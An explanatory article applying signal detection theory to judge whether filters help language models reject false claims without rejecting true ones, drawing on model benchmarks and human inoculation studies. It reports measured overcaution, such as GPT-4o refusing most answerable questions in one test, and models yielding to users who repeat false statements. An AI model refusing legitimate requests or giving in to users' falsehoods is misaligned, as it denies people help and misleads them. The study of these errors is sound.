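# Can an added filter make language models reject more false claims without rejecting more true ones?

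## The two error rates and what an added filter can change

A large language model is a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to judge claims as well as write them. Given the sentence "The city of Bokaro is in India", a model can answer "true" or "false", or give a number for how likely it is to be false. In screening, the model does this routinely, accepting or rejecting each statement as it arrives.

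Language models make mistakes when judging whether claims are true, and developers have many ways to add a step that might help. They can put a warning in the prompt, set a rule about which sources count, have the model look for evidence first, read the model's internal state with a small separate classifier, or train the model further. The phrase "epistemic filter" has no fixed meaning in the literature. Here it means any such step meant to reject false statements.

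An instruction to reject everything will make a model reject more false claims, so rejecting more false claims is weak evidence that a filter works. Judging the filter also requires knowing how many true claims it rejects. Psychologists worked out the arithmetic for this problem decades ago, in studies of people listening for faint tones.

### Four outcomes, two rates

A statement is either true or false, and the model either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Two rates describe them all. The true-rejection rate is the share of false statements that the model rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of true statements that it rejects. "True" and "false" here describe whether the rejection is correct, not whether the statement is true. The acceptance rates follow by subtraction, since a model that rejects 70% of false statements accepts the other 30%.

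Neither rate means much alone, because a screener can get a perfect score on either one without checking any statements. Rejecting everything gives a true-rejection rate of 100%, and accepting everything gives a false-rejection rate of 0%. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of models that check claims about locations, discards raw accuracy for this reason. A model that always answers "no" gets every false claim right, and the people who built the test chose the proportion of false claims.

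Averaging the two success rates gives some protection, but models with opposite errors can still have similar averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a benchmark of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the mean of the success rates on the two kinds of example) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, many of them wrongly, so Gemma needs to call it more often and Phi less often.

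### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory treats a model's ability to tell false statements from true ones separately from its cutoff for rejecting them. Suppose the model assigns each statement some amount of evidence that it is false. False statements get more on average, but the amounts vary, and the distributions for true and false statements overlap. The model rejects a statement when the evidence passes the cutoff, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion makes the model reject more false statements, but also more true ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to raise the rejection rate for false statements while lowering it for true ones is to reduce the overlap.

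In one of their examples, instructions to jurors about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed how willing the jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Telling a language model to be skeptical might easily have the same effect.

Two formulas give the two quantities. Write H for the true-rejection rate (the "hit rate" in the older vocabulary) and FA for the false-rejection rate (the "false-alarm rate"):

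d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The same change in rate adds more distance near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, a move from 98% to 99% adds more than ten times as much distance as a move from 50% to 51%.

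The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence of falsehood for false statements and for true ones. Zero means the screener cannot distinguish them. A negative value means it ranks true statements as more suspect than false ones.

The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The model leans toward accepting claims when c is positive and toward rejecting them when c is negative. General skepticism means that c falls while d′ stays the same.

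The separation is clean only if both bell curves have the same width, and Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that they did not in the models he tested. The criterion also reflects anything that tilts the answer, including a preference for one word. Dong and colleagues also asked 16 models their questions with the wording reversed, so that "No" meant "act". For four of the models, nearly all of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "No".

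Because z(0) and z(1) are infinite, d′ has no finite value when either rejection rate is 0 or 1, as when a filter produces no false rejections in a small test. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each count of statements, so that 0 rejections out of 50 become 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers set d′ to 0 for the two trivial screeners, whose rates are both 0 or both 1.

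A yes-or-no answer shows how a model performs at only one cutoff, while a graded score shows how it performs at every cutoff. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, obtained such a score by asking models whether a statement was true and taking the difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", averaged over both orders of the answer options. Plotting the true-rejection rate against the false-rejection rate at every cutoff gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It runs from the corner where the model accepts everything to the corner where it rejects everything. Random guessing gives the straight diagonal between these corners, and a good screener's curve lies far above it.

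The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false statement has a higher score for falsity than a randomly chosen true one. Under the equal-width assumption, the two measures of discrimination are related by d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

### Two filters that catch the same falsehoods

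For a hypothetical model that rejects 70% of false statements and 10% of true ones, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ ≈ 1.81 and c ≈ 0.38. The corresponding AUC is about 0.90.

Filter A raises the true-rejection rate to 85%, but it also raises the false-rejection rate from 10% to 22%. Since z(0.85) = 1.04 and z(0.22) = −0.77, d′ is still about 1.81, while c has dropped to −0.13. The model separates false claims from true ones as well as it did before, but it now rejects both more often.

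Filter B also reaches 85%, but holds the false-rejection rate at 10%. Here d′ ≈ 2.32 and the AUC is about 0.95, a real gain in discrimination. (The criterion moves as well, to 0.12, even though the model rejects no more true statements than it did. That is because c counts from the midpoint between the two distributions, and the midpoint shifts when they draw apart.)

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that grades damage to buildings, sets a tolerance of 0.10 in advance. It classifies a change as a shift of criterion alone if d′ moves by no more than 0.10 and c moves by more. Filter A easily meets both conditions. Any such tolerance is a convention, and a small test can miss a real difference of 0.10 or show one by chance.

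On a test set with equal numbers of false and true statements, Filter A raises accuracy from 80% to 81.5%. With four false statements for every true one, accuracy would rise from 74% to almost 84% without any better discrimination between true and false statements. *FearCaut-Qwen* makes the same observation about its own field. A looser criterion can raise the hit rate, the accuracy and the F1 score (which combines the hit rate with the share of positive calls that are correct) on a benchmark with many positive cases, while discrimination stays flat or gets worse.

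### When few of the claims are false

The proportion of false claims affects what a user experiences, but it doesn't affect either error rate, because each is a share of only the false claims or only the true ones. Suppose the model screens 10,000 claims, of which 500 (5%) are false and 9,500 are true.

| Screener | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Share of rejections that are correct | Accuracy |
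|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | – | 95.0% |
| Reject everything | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Model without filter | 350 | 950 | 26.9% | 89.0% |
| With Filter A | 425 | 2,090 | 16.9% | 78.4% |
| With Filter B | 425 | 950 | 30.9% | 89.8% |

Even without a filter, nearly three in four rejected claims are true, because there are so many true claims. With Filter A, the share rises to five in six. With Filter B, it falls to about 69%, perhaps a smaller improvement than its d′ would suggest. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because the screener that accepts everything scores highest on it without rejecting a single false claim.

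Filter A rejects 75 more false claims but also 1,140 more true ones, or about 15 true claims for each additional false one. Someone screening for claims that could kill a patient may find that tradeoff acceptable, but they could have achieved it without a filter by lowering the cutoff on the model's existing score.

### Filters in series

Many filters run after the model and can only add rejections. The filter checks each statement the model accepted, and the system rejects a statement if either the model or the filter rejects it. Medical statisticians call this the OR rule, or "believe the positive".

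Let FR be the model's own false-rejection rate. A share 1 − FR of the true statements gets past the model. If the filter rejects a share g of those, then

new false-rejection rate = FR + (1 − FR) × g

Since g cannot be negative, the false-rejection rate cannot fall, and it stays level only if the filter rejects none of the true statements that reach it. The true-rejection rate cannot fall either, because it follows the same formula, with g replaced by the share of surviving falsehoods that the filter catches. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives the equivalent result for pairs of diagnostic tests, assuming that the tests err independently. The formula above does not need that assumption, because g covers only statements that the model has already accepted.

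Suppose a filter of this kind is added after the invented model and rejects half of the remaining falsehoods and 2% of the remaining truths. The true-rejection rate becomes 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 85%, and the false-rejection rate becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8%. Although false rejections have increased, d′ has risen from 1.81 to about 2.22, so requiring no increase at all in false rejections would rule out a good filter.

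Adjusting the model's own cutoff can also reverse the increase in rejected true statements. For example, the cutoff could be set so that the model alone rejects about 8.2% of true statements and 66% of false ones. If the filter still rejects half of the false statements and 2% of the true ones that reach it, the pair rejects 10% of true statements and 83% of false ones. Without the filter, the model rejected 70% of false statements while also rejecting 10% of true ones.

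If a filter catches half of the remaining falsehoods, the gain is gone once g, the share of remaining truths it rejects, reaches 13%. The system then rejects 85% of false claims and 22% of true ones, the same rates as Filter A. Such a filter can tell false from true, since it rejects falsehoods at nearly four times the rate of truths. It still adds nothing, because lowering the cutoff on the model's own score would have picked out the remaining falsehoods just as well. A filter that can't tell false from true at all makes the system worse. If it rejects a random 20% of whatever the model accepts, the rates become 76% and 28%, and d′ falls to about 1.29.

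Assuming that two checks err independently tends to overstate the benefit of the second. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which doctors gave 1,309 patients with symptoms a stool test for bowel cancer, then repeated it. The first test flagged 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without. If the two tests' errors had been independent, together they would have been expected to catch 99% of cancers. But the repeat found no further cancer, because the one patient whom the first test missed tested negative again, and it flagged 48 more people without cancer. The share of flagged patients who had cancer fell from 6.5% to 4.8%. The hit rate is very uncertain with only ten cancers, but tests in general tend to repeat their own mistakes, and asking the same language model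 the same question twice risks the same problem.

The rule that false rejections cannot fall applies only to this arrangement. A step that reviews the model's rejections and may overturn them can reduce false rejections, but it can also reduce correct ones and cannot add any. A warning in the prompt or a round of training changes the model's judgment, so both rates can rise or fall.

### Moving along the curve and raising it

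Changing the cutoff on a score does not change how the score ranks the statements. Neither does squaring a positive score, rescaling it, or recalibrating it by any rule under which a higher input always gives a higher output. The ROC curve depends only on that ranking, so these operations can move the model along the curve but cannot change the curve itself. A fair test of a filter therefore adjusts the unfiltered model's cutoff until its false-rejection rate matches the filtered model's, then compares how many false statements each model rejects. If the filtered model rejects no more, the filter is no improvement over changing the cutoff.

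To raise the curve, a filter has to change the ranking. It can do this by adding information the model did not have, such as a document that settles the question, or by making better use of information the model already has.

Laubrock reports a clear case of the latter. He tested six open-weight models, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, simple classifiers that read the internal activations could tell true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly, but the answers of several raw models did not reflect this. The later training corrected the answers, largely by changing how the models used what they already represented. But on another judgment in the same work, whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the training lowered the d′ of the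 models' answers by 0.34 on average.

Dong and colleagues compared changes in criterion with changes in discrimination in their work on when models should act. Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations shifted its criterion. Training the model to imitate the altered copy also shifted the criterion, with no significant change in discrimination. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. Training on correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the criterion. Because interventions often change both, an experiment has to report both error rates.

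A filter with a higher AUC is better on average over all cutoffs, but it can still be worse at the cutoff a user needs, because two curves can cross. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models on detecting unsafe content and hallucinations (fluent but unsupported output), with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning generally raised the AUC, but when the tolerated false-alarm rate was under 1%, the models mostly caught more without it. A user would care about rates that low, because with 9,500 true claims in the queue, a 1% false-rejection rate already means 95 wrong rejections.

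### "Cannot tell" as a third answer

So far we have assumed that the model must accept or reject each claim. Many systems also let it abstain, and a filter may work mainly by increasing abstentions. The two error rates then depend on how abstentions are counted.

Suppose the model judges 100 false and 100 true statements. It rejects 56 of the false ones, answers "cannot tell" for 29 and accepts 15. Of the true ones, it rejects 5, abstains on 17 and accepts 78. If abstentions count as failures to reject, the rejection rates for false and true statements are 56% and 5%, and d′ is about 1.80. If they count as rejections, the rates are 85% and 22%, and d′ is about 1.81. Both points lie close to the original unfiltered model's curve, so letting the model abstain has not made it better at telling false statements from true ones. If the experimenter scores only the definite answers, however, the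 rates become 56 out of 71 and 5 out of 83, and d′ rises to about 2.35. This matches Filter B, but the increase comes entirely from removing the hard statements from the test.

The safest practice is to report all three answers separately for false and for true statements, so that a reader can compute the rates either way. If "cannot tell" must be counted as either a rejection or an acceptance, the choice should depend on what the system does with the claim. If the system withholds the claim, the answer works as a rejection; if it passes the claim on with a caveat, the answer works more like an acceptance. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, face the same choice with models that refuse harmful requests. They count a clarifying question as a non-refusal, and they warn that standard evaluations often score it as a refusal,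 which treats two very different behaviors as the same.

Abstentions can also identify the statements on which a filter would help most. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a rule called "believe the extreme", under which only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test. In the example, the 46 "cannot tell" statements would go to a filter that rejects half of the false ones and 2% of the true ones, and the system would accept the rest. It would then reject about 70% of false statements, as the original model did, and about 5% of true ones instead of 10%.

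## How false test statements are made, and how unfiltered models judge them

To measure the two error rates, an experimenter needs statements known to be true or false. Fact-checking websites supply real falsehoods, but far fewer truths. For *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) gathered 137,393 claims that fact-checkers had rated clearly true or clearly false, and 91% of them were false. Language models have also been trained on many of these sites, so a model may reject a claim only because it has memorized the verdict. Many experimenters therefore use synthetic falsehoods, which are false statements made for the test. If these are made carelessly, a filter can look far better or worse than it is.

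### Editing true statements

The simplest way to make a false test statement is to take a true sentence and swap a name, a date or a number. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called KaBLE that was built this way. The researchers took 500 facts from reference works such as Britannica, 50 in each of ten subjects, and made a small change to each. For example, "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" became "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994". Two of the researchers checked that every edited sentence was false.

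Each false sentence has a true counterpart, so the two classes match in topic and roughly in length. Without that match, a filter can score well without detecting falsehood. If most of the false statements were about medicine and most of the true ones about geography, a rule that rejected all medical claims would seem to help the model tell true from false.

The difficulty of false statements is harder to control. One false statement in KaBLE is that the Chinese government lends dragons to zoos (the original was presumably about pandas). Rejecting it requires no knowledge of zoos. If every model rejects such statements even without a filter, a test full of them can't show whether the filter helps. At the other extreme, KaBLE includes a statement about the word order of the Tobati language. A model that never learned this word order can only guess, and a warning in the prompt won't supply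 the missing fact.

Labels can also go out of date. Suzgun and colleagues use "English is the official language of the US" as an example of a false statement, which it was in 2024. President Trump made English the official language by executive order in March 2025, so a model that accepts the sentence today is right but would be marked wrong under the old label.

A second method is to add "not" to a sentence, which makes a true sentence false and a false one true, as in Laubrock's "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The labels are usually correct, but if "not" appears more often in one class than in the other, a model can use it to guess the label. A model that handles "not" badly will also make mistakes unrelated to its knowledge of Bokaro. Negating half of the statements in each class solves the first problem but not the second.

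Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, made false statements by flipping an answer instead of adding "not". They took yes-or-no questions with known answers and wrote two statements for each, "The answer to the question … is 'Yes'" and "The answer to the question … is 'No'". Judging either statement takes the same knowledge, but the wording is awkward and people rarely write such sentences.

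Multiple-choice exams are another source, since every question comes with wrong options. A question asking which vitamin the skin makes in sunlight yields one true statement (vitamin D) and perhaps three false ones (vitamins A, C and K). Exam writers often include an option that nobody would pick, which brings back the problem of absurd falsehoods. Questions that ask for the best answer cause more trouble, because the second-best treatment for a disease may still be good, so the statement made from it isn't clearly false.

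### Hiding the falsehood in a question

The question "When did the senator resign?" assumes that the senator resigned. Linguists call this a presupposition, and researchers can use a false one to test whether a model will correct a claim it wasn't asked to judge. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, wrote 1,104 German questions, each with the false presupposition that a party leader was at a rival party's conference. One was about the applause after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the Christian Democrats' conference. They asked three models every question three times, and annotators sorted the answers into rejections, answers that accepted the falsehood, and imprecise answers.

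GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50%, but its tables give 15.55%, and 50% is the share of answers in which Llama accepted the presupposition. A third of Llama's answers were imprecise, and counting those as rejections would also bring its rate to 50%, so the result depends heavily on how imprecise answers are scored.

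Every question in the test contained a falsehood, so GPT-4o's 84% rejection rate could come from good discrimination or from a readiness to dispute whatever the user assumes. GPT-4o seems to have relied partly on plausibility. It rejected 94% of the unlikely scenarios, such as a politician holding a language course at the conference, but only 74% of the likely ones, such as a speech, although both kinds were equally false. It also rejected more when the two parties were far apart politically. One answer used the argument that leading politicians rarely speak at a rival's conference. That argument is sensible, but a model that relies on it would also tend to reject true reports of unusual events. Measuring how often would require testing it on surprising but true statements.

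### Falsehoods that models write

Writing thousands of statements by hand is slow, so many experimenters ask a model to do it. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had five models each write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Grok, for example, falsely wrote that the boy in *Children of Heaven* steals shoes from a wealthy classmate. Every model then judged all the statements without seeing the true or false labels, and could answer "I don't know".

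On the films, GPT-5 agreed with its own labels 98.9% of the time but with Claude Opus 4's labels only 84.8% of the time. The same judge's score can therefore differ by 14 points depending on which model wrote the test. Each model labelled the statements it wrote, and the audit deliberately used no outside answer key, so when two models disagree, either may be wrong. A model that misremembers a plot can label its mistake as true, accept it later and be scored as correct.

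The scores also pool true and false statements and leave out "I don't know" answers, so they don't give separate error rates for true and false statements. They measure how consistently each model agrees with its own labels, which on films ranged from 91.7% to 98.9% across the five models.

In the last step, a simulated user repeated each model's own false statements back to it. Claude mostly resisted, GPT and Grok resisted less, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the false statements nearly half the time, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*.

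A smaller trial in the same work shows why resistance alone is a poor measure. The experimenters asked each model about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each of the 1,000 films, and pressed once more if the model didn't confirm it. GPT-5 eventually confirmed such a scene in 68% of the films, and Claude Opus 4 in 9%. A model that denied every scene would have seemed more resistant than either, but Dutta and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of the films do mention Hitler. If that estimate is right, Claude failed to confirm at least a fifth of the real references, even if every scene it did confirm was genuine.

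### Grading the size of the flaw

Experimenters can also vary how serious the flaw is. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *RefusalBench* for models that answer questions from a supplied passage. For the single-document test, they started with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly, so that later failures would come from the edits and not from hard questions. Models then edited the questions and passages using 176 strategies in six categories, including contradictions, false premises and missing information.

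Each category has three intensities. In one example, the original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The edited question asks only about "the company", and the edited passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company, so the question has no single answer and the model should refuse. At the lowest intensity, the flaw is minor enough that a competent model should still answer. These items serve as controls, and refusing them counts as a false alarm.

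The controls change the picture of GPT-4o completely. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, which looks excellent, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. If we treat refusals as rejections, d′ is at most about 1.5 and c is about −1 or lower, a very strong lean toward refusing. Across the models, the two kinds of error had a correlation of −0.78: models that missed fewer flaws refused more good questions. Differences in criterion would produce just this pattern. (Refusing to answer is not the same as calling a statement false, so these rates can't stand in for a true-or-false baseline.)

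The method's weak point is that models both make the edits and check them. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the edits that all four checking models approved. This was sensible because, on the single-document version, models approved 91% of their own edits but only 82% of other models' edits. A human expert then checked a sample and approved 93% of the single-document items and 88% of the multi-document ones. A perfect model might appear to fail on the 12% of multi-document items that the expert did not approve.

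### When the false class is not false

False claims often appear inside a longer text, such as a news report that a town's water is unsafe, with an invented laboratory result and a quotation from an official. Experimenters can ask a model to write such documents. But a single label then has to apply to the whole document, even though most of its statements may be true.

The wording of such documents can reveal that they are false. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, asked two models to write neutral texts and misinformation on the same topics. Vague phrases such as "many residents", "some experts" and "in recent months" appeared about 0.9 to 1.7 times per paragraph in the misinformation and never in the neutral texts. A filter that only searched for these phrases would separate the two classes well without checking any facts. An experimenter can test for this problem by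 first running such a crude filter and measuring how far its AUC exceeds 0.5.

The same work includes an audit worth considering for any experiment that uses model-written falsehoods. Four models wrote misleading narratives about recent events in elections, public services, health, finance and education. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, also scored every text for how credible it would seem to an average reader and whether people would share it. Of the 10,794 texts, 8,201 passed.

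Two annotators then checked 150 of the accepted texts against the facts. They found 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading. None was verifiably false, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of false texts is 0% to 2.5%. All 8 misleading texts came from one fabricated statistic, which the experimenters had introduced through a prompt. On the 60 texts that both annotators examined, they often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable, but always agreed on which texts were problematic.

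The requests for misinformation produced mostly true text, probably in part because of how the texts were selected. GPT-4o-mini judged how believable the texts seemed, not whether they were false. It also accepted sober reports more often than deceptive texts that asked something of the reader. With the topic and event held fixed, it accepted 90% of third-person reports and 45% of texts that gave the reader instructions.

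On a set like this, the share of "false" statements that a model rejects mostly measures how often it rejects true ones. Suppose an experimenter uses the 150 texts as the false class, and the invented model from the previous section rejects the 8 misleading texts at its 70% rate for false statements and the other 142 at its 10% rate for true ones. It then rejects about 20 of the 150, or 13%, whereas a perfect screener would reject only the 8 misleading texts, or 5%. Filter A, which only shifts the criterion, raises the model's rate to 25%, while Filter B, which improves discrimination, raises it to 14%. Judged by this rate, Filter A looks much more effective than Filter B, even though only Filter B helps the model tell true statements from false ones.

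Including genuine texts for comparison would show that something was wrong, because d′ would be between 0.1 and 0.2 in all three cases. But the cause would still be unclear, since a model that really couldn't detect falsehoods would get the same result.

Kanaan and colleagues accept this consequence. Their models rated the genuine texts only slightly more credible than the generated ones, but the researchers do not count this as a failure to detect falsehoods. For their later experiments, they wrote 196 notices that were false by construction, each with a genuine counterpart. Some of these notices, however, concern schedules and locations that a model cannot check.

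### How models judge without a filter

In 2024, Suzgun and colleagues asked 15 models whether each KaBLE statement was true, with "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as the options. They counted "undeterminable" as correct for false statements and wrong for true ones, in effect treating it as a rejection. On average, the models rejected 74.5% of the false statements and 14.3% of the true ones.

Most of the models did better on true statements, but some of the Claude models did the opposite. Claude 3 Opus was right on 85.0% of the true statements and 94.4% of the false ones. (One passage of the paper gives 96.8% for the latter, but that figure belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

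Song and colleagues found that all three models they tested tended to judge statements false. The models read a passage and then judged a statement about it. One passage described quartz, and the question was whether the mineral could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT rejected both the statement that the answer is "Yes" and the statement that it is "No".

The table converts both sets of results into the measures from the previous section. Song and colleagues left out "unknown" answers, which were rare except with Mistral.

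| Test | Model | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | GPT-4o | 91.4% | 4.2% | 3.09 | 0.18 |
| | GPT-4 | 83.0% | 9.4% | 2.27 | 0.18 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 49.4% | 10.2% | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| | Llama-3 70B | 79.8% | 8.6% | 2.20 | 0.27 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.8% | 13.8% | 2.94 | −0.38 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 94.4% | 15.0% | 2.63 | −0.28 |
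| Song and colleagues | GPT-4 | 82% | 26% | 1.56 | −0.13 |
| | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 78% | 47% | 0.84 | −0.34 |
| | Mistral 7B | 73% | 57% | 0.45 | −0.39 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 appear in both tests. Both tended to accept statements in the first and reject them in the second. GPT-4 rejected almost the same share of false statements each time, but nearly three times as many true ones in the second test. This tendency depends on the test as well as on the model, so it makes little sense to call language models in general credulous or skeptical. To measure a filter's effect, an experimenter has to run the same model on the same statements without it.

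Small changes in wording can also shift how readily models reject statements. When Suzgun and colleagues put "I believe that" in front of each statement before asking whether it was true, average rejections rose from 74.5% to 77.4% for false statements and from 14.3% to 16.3% for true ones. Computed from these averages, d′ stays at 1.73 while c falls from 0.20 to about 0.11, so the models rejected slightly more statements overall without getting better at telling true from false.

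The models sometimes rejected a false statement even when nobody had asked about its truth. The right answer to "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is always yes, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% when p was true to 54.4% when it was false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tests this further with 18 verbs and with instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking.

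Song and colleagues also tried to correct the lean they had found by having each model rewrite the passage and the question before judging. This worked for GPT-3.5. Its rejections of true statements fell from 47% to 38%, while it still rejected about 78% of the false ones, so its d′ rose from 0.84 to 1.09. For GPT-4, rewriting raised rejections of true statements from 26% to 45% and of false ones from 82% to 90%, so its d′ fell from 1.56 to 1.39 and its c from −0.13 to −0.57. Judged by the false statements alone, rewriting would seem to have helped GPT-4 and done nothing for GPT-3.5.

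When judging real claims, models also sometimes decline to give a verdict. Qazi and colleagues tested nine models on 5,000 of their fact-checked claims, 2,967 false and 2,033 true, in 47 languages. The larger models gave definite verdicts less often, but were more accurate when they did. GPT-4o was right in up to 89% of its definite verdicts, but gave one on fewer than 40% of the claims in some conditions. The smallest Llama-2 model gave a verdict on up to 88% of the claims, but its accuracy was as low as about 60%, close to the 59% it would have scored by answering "false" to every claim.

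OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, came closest to combining the two, with 84% accuracy on the 72% of claims it judged. These scores pool true and false claims, so they don't show whether each model leaned toward accepting or rejecting claims. The models are also old. Even the newest in any of these true-or-false tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in the RIT audit, date from 2025, and their successors may well lean differently.

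## Tests on people, and the standard of evidence they suggest

Psychologists ran into the same problem while testing ways to protect people from misinformation. The best-known method, inoculation, shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they will recognize the real thing later, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. Technology companies now use inoculation messages around the world. Researchers disagree about whether the messages make people better at spotting falsehoods or only more suspicious of news in general.

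### The dispute over inoculation

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with two browser games. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, the player spreads fake news and gathers followers with six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! takes about 5 minutes and covers three techniques common in COVID-19 misinformation. People rated headlines or tweets from 1 to 7, usually for how reliable they seemed, before and after playing. Most of the experiments had a control group that played Tetris or did nothing.

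Roozenbeek, van der Linden, Basol, Maertens and their colleagues ran these experiments and concluded that the games help people spot misinformation, because ratings of the false items fell. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, computed ROC curves from the raw data of five of the papers, treating each point on the rating scale as a cutoff. The table shows some of their results. Their bias measure runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean people were readier to call items false (c has the opposite sign). The "after" figures average all the later tests.

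| Experiment | Game | People | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | Bad News | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | Bad News | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| | Tetris | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, first experiment | Bad News | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
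| | Tetris | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Basol and colleagues, 2021, second study | Go Viral! | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| | Tetris | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The largest experiment did show a small gain in AUC, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of headlines. The two true headlines were about Brexit and President Trump's wish for a border wall, and players rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. The three false ones, which the researchers had invented, averaged 2.61. A player who became suspicious of everything could easily lower the rating of an invented story about *Game of Thrones*, but would be unlikely to doubt that Trump wanted a wall.

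Basol and colleagues used more obscure true items in 2020, such as a tweet about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. There were only 3 of them, against 18 false ones, and the original paper didn't mention them. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them in the analysis, they found that Bad News players had lowered their ratings of both true and false tweets, with no significant change in AUC. Easier items explain the apparent gain in the last Go Viral! experiment more simply. The gain appeared only in a follow-up a week later, which used these new items, and the Tetris players improved as well.

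Ratings of false items often fell further than ratings of true ones. A change of criterion can produce this pattern even if judgment doesn't improve. Suppose someone with a d′ of 2 rejects 60% of false headlines and 4% of true ones. If this person becomes more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart, the rates might rise to 71% and 7%. Rejections of false headlines go up by 11 points and rejections of true ones by only 3, because few true headlines lie close to the cutoff.

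Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled the experiments and estimated that AUC rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played an inoculation game and by 0.09 in the control groups. The difference of 0.08 was far from significant (p = 0.61). Bias rose by 0.57 in the game groups and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference (p = 0.012).

The result on discrimination is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Judging by the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so the games could have produced a modest gain that the analysis missed. Each person's AUC is also very noisy when a test has two or three true items.

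*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analyzed far more data and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that inoculation consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. The meta-analysis combined 33 experiments on videos as well as games, with 37,025 participants in total. It used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates both the effect in each experiment and the typical effect across all of them. Van der Linden, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had also co-written some of the disputed papers.

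The two analyses conflict less on discrimination than they seem to. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also saw a small rise in AUC among players, but couldn't show that it was larger than the rise in the control groups. A bigger set of experiments may have been precise enough to show a difference.

The conflict over bias is harder to explain. Part of it may come from the measure, because the bias score that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used also goes up when only the false headlines lose credibility, just as Filter B lowered c without rejecting any more true statements. The measure can't be the whole explanation, since ratings of true items also fell in most of their data.

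In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the false items in them shared a flaw, such as unrealistically clear signs of being false, adding more experiments would not remove it. Stafford still counts the analysis as evidence for inoculation, but he contrasts it with a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found more skepticism without better discrimination. *Re-examining the bad news game*, which used Indian headlines, also found no sign that playing Bad News improved discrimination.

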